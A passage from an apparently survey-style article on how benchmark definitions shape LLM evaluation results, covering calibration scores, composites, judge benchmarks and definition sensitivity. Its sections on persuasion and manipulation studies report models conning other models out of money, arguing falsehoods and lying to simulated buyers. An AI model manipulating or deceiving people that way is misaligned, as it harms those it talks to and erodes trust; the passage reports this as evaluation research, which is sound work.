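BBQ's two versions are at opposite ends of this scale. BBQ includes the version with enough information as a comparison, not as a measure of bias. Desai and colleagues analysed accuracy averaged over both versions, so part of its agreement with reasoning may come from the comparison questions. Reporting the two versions separately would fix that without requiring agreement on what bias is.

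Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguish knowing what people consider wrong, as in ETHICS, from behaving well, as in MACHIAVELLI. The construct "ethical" could refer to either a model's knowledge or its conduct, and a developer who reports only ETHICS has chosen knowledge without saying so.

Calibration shows a purer measurement problem. A model is calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident, and hardly anyone disputes that definition. Take two models that answer yes-or-no questions. One is always 50 per cent confident and right half the time, and the other is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is 0.25 for the first and

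$$0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$$

for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model wins. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, and a direct measure of calibration error at only 0.201. The Brier score is a poor way to compare the calibration of different models.

If two benchmarks have nothing in common except that both depend on capability, their correlation will be roughly the product of their correlations with capability. For ETHICS and TruthfulQA that is 0.82 × 0.81, or about 0.66, although one is about morals and the other about myths. A partial correlation removes this shared part. With $c$ for capability,

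$$\rho_{xy \cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{xy} - \rho_{xc}\,\rho_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{xc}^2)(1 - \rho_{yc}^2)}}.$$

Desai and colleagues did not make such a correction, but they suggest it for future work. Without it, the strong agreement between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks could mean that the benchmarks fail to separate the two abilities, or that the abilities are distinct but improve together as developers build larger models. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. The open models in this study also vary widely in size, from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, which could produce the same kind of correlation.

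### Constructs with parts that need not correlate

Weak agreement can be harmless too. Desai and colleagues give the example of the APGAR score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs, including heart rate, breathing and muscle tone. The signs need not correlate, and dropping breathing because it agreed poorly with skin colour would make the test worse. The parts of such a composite together make up the construct, whereas the items of a vocabulary test all reflect one ability.

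Many benchmark constructs may be composites. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2 per cent of the papers they reviewed described the phenomenon being measured as having several parts. Desai and colleagues' "unsafe behaviour" group combines WMDP, a quiz on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, with tests of sycophancy and of advanced AI risks. There is little reason to expect a sycophantic model to know more about pathogens. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the item-level comparison may be unsuitable for composites, because it assumes that each benchmark measures roughly one thing.

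WMDP scores also mix knowledge with willingness to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and the scoring rule counted refusals as wrong answers. A refusal from a model that knows the answer therefore counts the same as a wrong answer from a model that doesn't.

### Nine ways to measure persuasion

The same confusion affects tests of persuasion, which developers and regulators use to judge whether a model is safe to release. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published methods to a common setup and ran them on the same fifteen models. GPT-4.1 mini played the person to be persuaded in every method that needed one.

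They define persuasion as an intentional attempt to influence someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication. It includes both rational persuasion, which openly uses arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits the other party's reasoning. One of the nine methods, a debate, ranked the models unreliably, largely because of a limit on message length. For each of the other eight, the table shows the correlation between the method's ranking and a capability score based on two standard benchmarks.

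| Method | The model's task | Type | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a view on a social issue | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Get a simulated person to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get another model to say a secret word unawares | Manipulation | 0.58 |
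| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant model into a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con another model into giving money | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince another model of a falsehood | Manipulation | −0.57 |

The average correlation between two of these rankings was 0.25. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of the nine methods and last on another. Noise could lower the correlations, so Dementaviciute and colleagues estimated each method's reliability by splitting its items in half and comparing the resulting rankings. If methods $a$ and $b$ have reliabilities $r_a$ and $r_b$ and an observed correlation of $\rho$, their correlation without noise would be about $\rho/\sqrt{r_a r_b}$. This correction raised the average only to 0.29, so the methods rank the models differently even after accounting for noise.

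The five rational methods agreed fairly well with one another (0.56). The three manipulation methods agreed neither with one another (0.03) nor with the rational ones (0.06). This suggests that persuasion is at least two constructs, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the eight methods, and no grouping remained significant after they corrected for the number tried. The classification of methods as rational or manipulative is also debatable, since the prompt for Benign Request lists fifteen manipulative strategies for the model to use.

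Capability explains some of the agreement. Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlate with each other at 0.56, and with capability at 0.90 and 0.63 respectively. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.57 between them, so controlling for it leaves a partial correlation close to zero. For False Claim and Reduce Meat, controlling for capability raises the correlation from −0.11 to 0.39. Across all eight methods, it lowers the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15.

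Refusals explain more of the low agreement between methods than the first count suggests. The main analysis scored each refused attempt as zero. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, refused every game of MakeMeSay. Excluding refusals raised the average agreement to 0.34, but some models decline without refusing outright. When asked to argue for a falsehood, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected it instead in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with a median of 63 per cent for the fifteen models. When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the paragraphs that argued for the falsehood, False Claim's average correlation with the other methods rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

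A published persuasion score thus combines ability with willingness. This combination may be useful to someone deciding whether to release a model as it stands, but a low score could falsely reassure anyone worried that users will remove the model's safeguards, who needs to know its ability alone. Because these two uses require measuring different constructs, no improvement to False Claim's items would let one number serve both.

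### Manipulation in five environments

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* and found even less agreement. They placed each model in several environments, such as a negotiation, a debate and a sales conversation, and ranked the models by how much they manipulated when the prompt allowed it. Among the first five environments, the average correlation between pairs was 0.055, and four of the ten pairs were negatively correlated. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in sales. Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate.

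Six models are very few for comparing rankings. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of six models has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, so chance alone could easily produce the most extreme values in the study, −0.60 and 0.55. An average near zero over ten pairs is evidence against a strong common tendency, but it can't rule out a modest one.

Some of the five measures also don't match the study's own definition of manipulation, which is to influence someone by distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine an informed decision. The sales score fits well because it counts misleading and false answers to a buyer's questions. The debate score measures how far jurors changed their minds, which depends on the model's success at persuading them as well as on its dishonesty. The score in the village game is the share of tokens that a model keeps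 for itself from a common pool, and a model can be selfish without misleading anyone. The committee score comes from a private rating that the model gives before the discussion starts, when it hasn't yet tried to influence anyone. A model that lies to buyers but shares its tokens would rank differently on the sales and village scores even if its tendency to manipulate were stable.

The low average is therefore better evidence that the five scores measure different things than that models have no stable tendency. The persuasion study avoids some of this difficulty by checking reliability and examining refusals, but both studies give reason for caution about calling one model more manipulative than another based on a single test.

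### Benchmarks for judges

Many of the benchmarks in these audits use a language model to grade answers, and researchers choose these judges using judge benchmarks. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on three judge benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where the gold labels record which of two answers experts prefer, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. A high score on a judge benchmark can mean that a model shares people's preferences or that it spots errors well.

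Some of the changes in rank between benchmarks occur because scores are close together. On MT-Bench, the judges' agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, ranges only from 0.376 to 0.511, so tiny differences move a model several places. On JudgeBench, kappa ranges from 0.271 to 0.875. Llama's kappa there is 0.283, so its low rank reflects a real weakness.

Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can be consistent but systematically wrong. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts across repeated tests, with a reliability above 0.95, but of the 21 judges, it was the most biased by an answer's position in the prompt. Desai and colleagues regraded four of their benchmarks with a second judge, and their main results held, so one judge's biases probably did not produce those results, although two judges can share a bias.

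## Ways to keep definitions apart in evaluation

The audits examined finished benchmarks, where it is often too late to find out which definition a label is based on. Researchers have also proposed ways to separate definitions while a benchmark's makers are still deciding what to test.

### Writing down the definition

Bean and colleagues turned their review into a checklist for benchmark makers. They want makers to define the phenomenon precisely, say which aspects they leave out, and measure its parts separately. If there is no agreed definition, it can help to state what the phenomenon is not. For instance, repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. They also recommend publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every skipped item.

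Bean and colleagues try the checklist on GSM8K, whose makers attributed its difficulty to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. They suggest annotating each problem with how much of each skill it requires. They consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but want a clearer account of how its problems relate to logical reasoning in general.

Subramonian and colleagues offer two lists of questions, one conceptual and one operational, matching the two sides of their taxonomy. The conceptual questions cover which capabilities the task involves and how others might contest the correct answers. The operational questions include what the field could conclude if a model did exceptionally well. Suppose critics complain that a benchmark neglects "real-world" text. If its makers never defined "real-world", they can name the domains they had in mind. If they defined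 it but couldn't get the data, they have a measurement problem.

Answering such questions takes little work compared with collecting labels, but nobody has shown that it improves benchmarks. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their framework. Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hate speech gives some reason for doubt, because a short definition did not improve agreement among annotators. A paper can tell readers what a benchmark's creators meant without having much effect on the labels.

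Someone also has to choose the definition. Subramonian and colleagues urge benchmark makers to prioritise the views of marginalised people rather than weigh all sides equally, a position that others will dispute.

### Listing the parts before writing items

Wallach and colleagues work through the example of measuring how much demeaning text about social groups a system produces. They first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then list linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. An output's score is the number of times these patterns occur in it.

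All of this happens before anyone writes guidelines or trains annotators, so people with no technical background can object while changes are still easy to make. They might point out that the list omits slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". They might also object that the sum treats every pattern as equally demeaning, in which case the disagreement about what "demeaning" means becomes one about how much weight each pattern should get.

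In *ECBD*, Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) present a more formal procedure, adapted from evidence-centred design, a method for building educational tests. They divide a benchmark into five modules: the capabilities to measure, the pool of items, how models are prompted or trained for the test, the selection of items from the pool, and the conversion of responses into scores. For each module, benchmark makers use a worksheet, which has 20 questions in total, to describe their choices, justify them and provide evidence.

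Liu and colleagues applied the worksheet to the papers behind three benchmarks. SuperGLUE's makers treat "causal reasoning" as part of general language understanding, but they neither define it nor explain the connection. HELM's makers reused BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from real users, to measure social bias among other things, but did not explain why it suits that purpose. One of HELM's bias metrics measures how far a model's mentions of different groups depart from an equal split. This builds in the contestable assumption that fairness means mentioning each group equally often.

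These examples show that the worksheet can expose gaps in existing benchmarks, at least when its designers fill it in. Liu and colleagues left user studies to future work, so it is not yet known whether the worksheet helps people build better benchmarks. They warn that the documentation and experiments could be expensive, and that benchmark makers may treat the worksheet as a formality.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends that benchmark makers start from a theory of the construct that specifies its parts and the behaviour each part predicts. For theory of mind, it cites a review that found 220 tasks and measures in psychological studies, while many AI benchmarks rely on false-belief stories alone. Ying and colleagues concede that parts which belong together in people may not do so in models, so benchmark makers would also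 need to check whether they do.

They also compared existing labels with the judgements of 117 participants, using 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, mostly about social and moral reasoning. On average, responses agreed with the benchmark's label 69.7 per cent of the time. On a test of supportive language, agreement was 45 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. One of its statements was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." Participants gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, but its label is "unsupportive".

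A comparison like this can show benchmark makers early that their definition differs from other people's, but not whether the label is wrong. Ying and colleagues advise keeping items that divide people if the situation itself is ambiguous, not just the wording of the question. The main drawback is the time and money needed to collect many human judgements for each item.

### One long rulebook or several sets of labels

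Benchmark makers who want a single definition can write it out in more detail. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, did this for categories of harmful content at Cisco. Their "constitution" for harassment has more than 300 lines of rules, exceptions and examples. Human annotators can't keep that much in mind, so language models apply it.

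On real ChatGPT conversations, pairs of models given only a one-paragraph definition disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations. With the constitutions, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3, and the largest reduction was 57-fold. Some of this reduction may occur because the constitutions exclude things like fiction without a real target, and models that flag fewer conversations have fewer chances to disagree.

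Labeling harassment more consistently doesn't settle how it should be defined. Cisco's earlier documents contradicted one another on whether harassment includes criticism of a public figure's professional performance. Berlin and Swanda's team debated the question and wrote down a decision. The models can now apply that decision consistently, but anyone who disagrees with it will still think some labels are wrong.

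Berlin and Swanda also label intent and content separately. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. If a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread that coordinates abuse, the conversation may have harmful content but no harmful intent. A company that only wants to block harmful output needs the content label, while a security team looking for repeat abusers needs the intent label.

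The alternative to a single rulebook is to label the same items under several definitions. Doing this by hand multiplies the cost, but language models make it cheaper. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three models label the same texts under four or five published definitions of each of six concepts. If $y_{u,d}$ is the label of text $u$ under definition $d$, and $U$ is the set of texts, the disagreement between two definitions is

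$$\delta_{d,d'} = \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbf{1}[y_{u,d} \neq y_{u,d'}],$$

which is the share of texts whose label changes. The average over all pairs of definitions is the definition sensitivity. Since new wording alone can change labels, Mamaev and colleagues also paraphrased some definitions without changing their rules. The average disagreement between two wordings of one definition is the paraphrase floor. These are the percentages for one of the models, Gemma 4 31B:

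| Concept | Definition sensitivity | Paraphrase floor |
|---|---|---|
| Assassination | 53.7 | 11.7 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 | 13.8 |
| Protest | 39.5 | 5.6 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 | 7.6 |
| Fake news | 17.2 | 9.7 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 | 1.6 |

In one text, about a dozen people outside a high school call on a school board member to resign. This is a protest under a definition that requires at least three participants but not under one that requires at least 50, and all three models changed their labels to match. Depending on the model and the definition, between 5.5 and 72.0 per cent of the same 3,249 texts were labelled as protests.

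The concepts aren't directly comparable because Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases of protest and assassination but drew the hate speech texts at random. No model labelled more than 3.3 per cent of the hate speech texts as hate speech under any definition, so there was little to disagree about. The study shows that the models' labels depend on the definition, but without human labels it doesn't show that the models apply each definition correctly.

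The models could also answer "indeterminate", for example if a text didn't give the size of a crowd. Under one definition, Gemma gave this answer for 63.2 per cent of the protest texts. A benchmark with only yes-or-no labels needs a rule for labelling such texts, and Mamaev and colleagues point out that this rule becomes part of the gold labels. They recommend reporting the rule and the number of texts it affects.

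### From "tests inference" to a profile of scores

In a hypothetical example of these steps, a benchmark's makers have 200 sentence pairs that they claim test "inference". When they try to define the term, they find they have two definitions, a strict one from logic and an everyday one based on what a typical reader would conclude. They decide to keep both, assume that the sentences in each pair describe the same people and events, and exclude pairs that need specialist knowledge.

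They then sort the pairs into four types:

- **Plain:** "Three boys are jumping" and "Three kids are jumping".
- **Near-synonyms:** "She is cutting a tomato" and "She is slicing a tomato".
- **Implicatures:** "Some guests left" and "Some guests stayed".
- **Signals:** "Ana nodded when Ben called the plan absurd" and "Ana thinks the plan is absurd".

Each pair gets a strict label and an everyday label. The two labels are the same for plain pairs. For the other types, the strict label is neutral and the everyday label is entailment. A model answers every pair twice, once with each definition in its prompt, and the makers score each run against the labels for that definition. The table gives the number of correct answers for two invented models.

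| Type | Pairs | Model X, strict | Model X, everyday | Model Y, strict | Model Y, everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| Near-synonyms | 40 | 36 | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Implicatures | 30 | 27 | 9 | 12 | 27 |
| Signals | 30 | 27 | 12 | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 200 | 185 | 132 | 137 | 177 |

X is the better choice for catching unsupported claims in summaries, and Y for building an assistant that has to work out what people mean. The rows also show where each model goes wrong. Y, for instance, often treats an implicature as a strict consequence even when told not to.

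The profile requires two sets of labels, two runs per model and more items. With only 30 pairs of a type, a score of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 points. Some of Porada and colleagues' scores for separate types of coreference were similarly uncertain because they came from small counts. Sorting pairs into types also takes judgement. "Playing football" and "playing soccer" could be a plain pair in one country and a near-synonym pair in another.

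### Keeping only the items that everyone agrees on

Dropping the disputed items and scoring models on the rest leaves only uncontroversial labels, but it can hide differences between models. In the example, X beats Y by 95 to 90 on the remaining 100 plain pairs, even though Y is much better at everyday inference. The result also does not measure how either model handles the other 100 pairs, including those that matter most to the people choosing between the models.

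Porada and colleagues reject this idea for coreference because the disputed types have unclear boundaries and researchers would still need a definition. The relations left after removing everything that several teams' definitions disagree on may not match what any of those teams meant by coreference.

The core also depends on which datasets are compared. Adding LitBank, which covers only six categories of entity, would remove every mention of a sword or a set of keys. Evaluators also need to decide how to score links to the removed mentions. If "the mayor" in "Ana is the mayor" is no longer in the gold labels, a system that links it to Ana could lose precision unless the scorer ignores the link.

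The items on which the definitions agree are still useful as one score in a profile, because a wrong answer there can't be explained by a difference in definition. To find out how much a particular difference in definition matters, Porada and colleagues suggest comparing datasets that differ as little as possible in other ways.

### Searching across benchmarks

A benchmark's makers can compare it with another instrument, and the result is easiest to interpret when both use the same definition. In Wallach and colleagues' example, the second instrument could be a classifier trained to find the same demeaning patterns. Often, however, no other instrument uses the same definition.

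People who use benchmarks but don't build them can't tell from a name like "programming" what the items cover. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney et al., 2026) presents a search tool for them. A user describes a use case in ordinary words, and a language model writes three sample test questions for it in different formats. The tool then finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites, and another language model removes those that are clearly off topic. A search takes about five seconds.

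Diddee and colleagues used it to look for gaps in coverage. When they searched for items on writing functions in Python, a language model judged 87 per cent of the results relevant, compared with 10 per cent for the programming language Go. A high score for "programming" may therefore be weak evidence of ability in Go.

They also tested whether items for the same use case rank models alike. They took use cases that already had a dedicated benchmark, found related items with BenchBrowser, and ranked eight models on both sets. Small sets give noisy rankings, so they calculated

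$$\Delta = \tau_{\text{gold}} - \tau_{\text{ret}}.$$

Here $\tau_{\text{gold}}$ is Kendall's tau between the model ranking on the whole dedicated benchmark and the ranking on a random subset of it the same size as the retrieved set. $\tau_{\text{ret}}$ is Kendall's tau between the ranking on the retrieved items and the ranking on a benchmark subset of that size. If $\Delta$ is near zero, the retrieved items rank the models in about the same order as the benchmark does.

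$\Delta$ was small for some use cases but large for others, and some rankings were reversed. Models that ranked at the top of a multiple-choice test on Hinduism came almost last on retrieved items where they had to choose how a text continues. Reading the items suggested three causes: a different format or scoring rule, a different definition of the skill, and a shift from recalling something to applying it. For "solving puzzles", the dedicated benchmark has questions about rows of coloured objects, while one retrieved item is a crossword beginner's request for help.

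That last example also suggests a weakness in the method, since some of the retrieved items may simply be poor tests of the skill. Diddee and colleagues had practitioners rate the items and kept only use cases with an average of at least "partially relevant", which still allows many bad matches. The practitioners often disagreed with one another, and for these use cases they gave an average relevance rating of 0.58, while the language model gave 0.88. BenchBrowser is a quick way to find items worth reading, but its rankings alone don't prove that two benchmarks define a skill differently. The study also didn't test whether people who use the tool choose better models. Users still have to decide which results fit their own definition.

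### The case for a single score

A profile of eight scores for each model is harder to use than a single number. Subramonian and colleagues note that benchmarks make it easy to compare a rapidly growing number of models, and a composite score makes it easier still. Someone who has to choose one model will combine the scores somehow, and if the formula is published, others can at least inspect it. Bean and colleagues also accept that combining several measures can be useful when none is adequate alone.

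Composite rankings can be quite stable too when the weights change. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run an online shop, combines scores for business results, reliability and continuity. It also reports its ranking of seven models under two other sets of weights. One set swapped fifth and sixth place, and the other changed nothing.

Weights matter much more when systems that do better on one part tend to do worse on another, as with refusal and over-refusal. In the inference example, X beats Y by 317 points to 314 when the strict and everyday totals are added. If everyday inference counts double, Y wins by 491 to 449. If strict inference counts double, X wins by 502 to 451. The benchmark includes both definitions, but people who disagree about which is more important will now disagree about the weights.

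The choice of which sessions and benchmarks to include can affect results as much as the weights do. In *CogArena* (2026), which tests agents on behavioural experiments, the models rank in the same order under four sets of weights. But leaving sessions that couldn't be measured out of the average raises one model's score from 26.4 to 48.3 and affects which models come second to fourth. *BenchScope* (2026) examines a composite of six benchmarks, two of which rank models almost identically. Removing one of those two drops the leading model to fourth place, and the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the weights did. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) adds that missing scores change each model's effective weights.

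A weighted average also lets a strength make up for a serious weakness. A system that reads every date on an invoice correctly but only 20 per cent of the amounts averages 60 per cent, the same as one that reads 60 per cent of each correctly. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends setting minimum standards that no other score can offset, and reporting the composite as a secondary summary alongside all its component scores. Evaluators should base the weights on the intended use, publish them before the test, and try plausible alternative weights.

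Reporting a profile, with a separate score for each definition, seems the best compromise because readers can easily calculate a composite from it but can't recover it from a composite. A bank and a newspaper, for example, can then weight the same results differently without running the models again.
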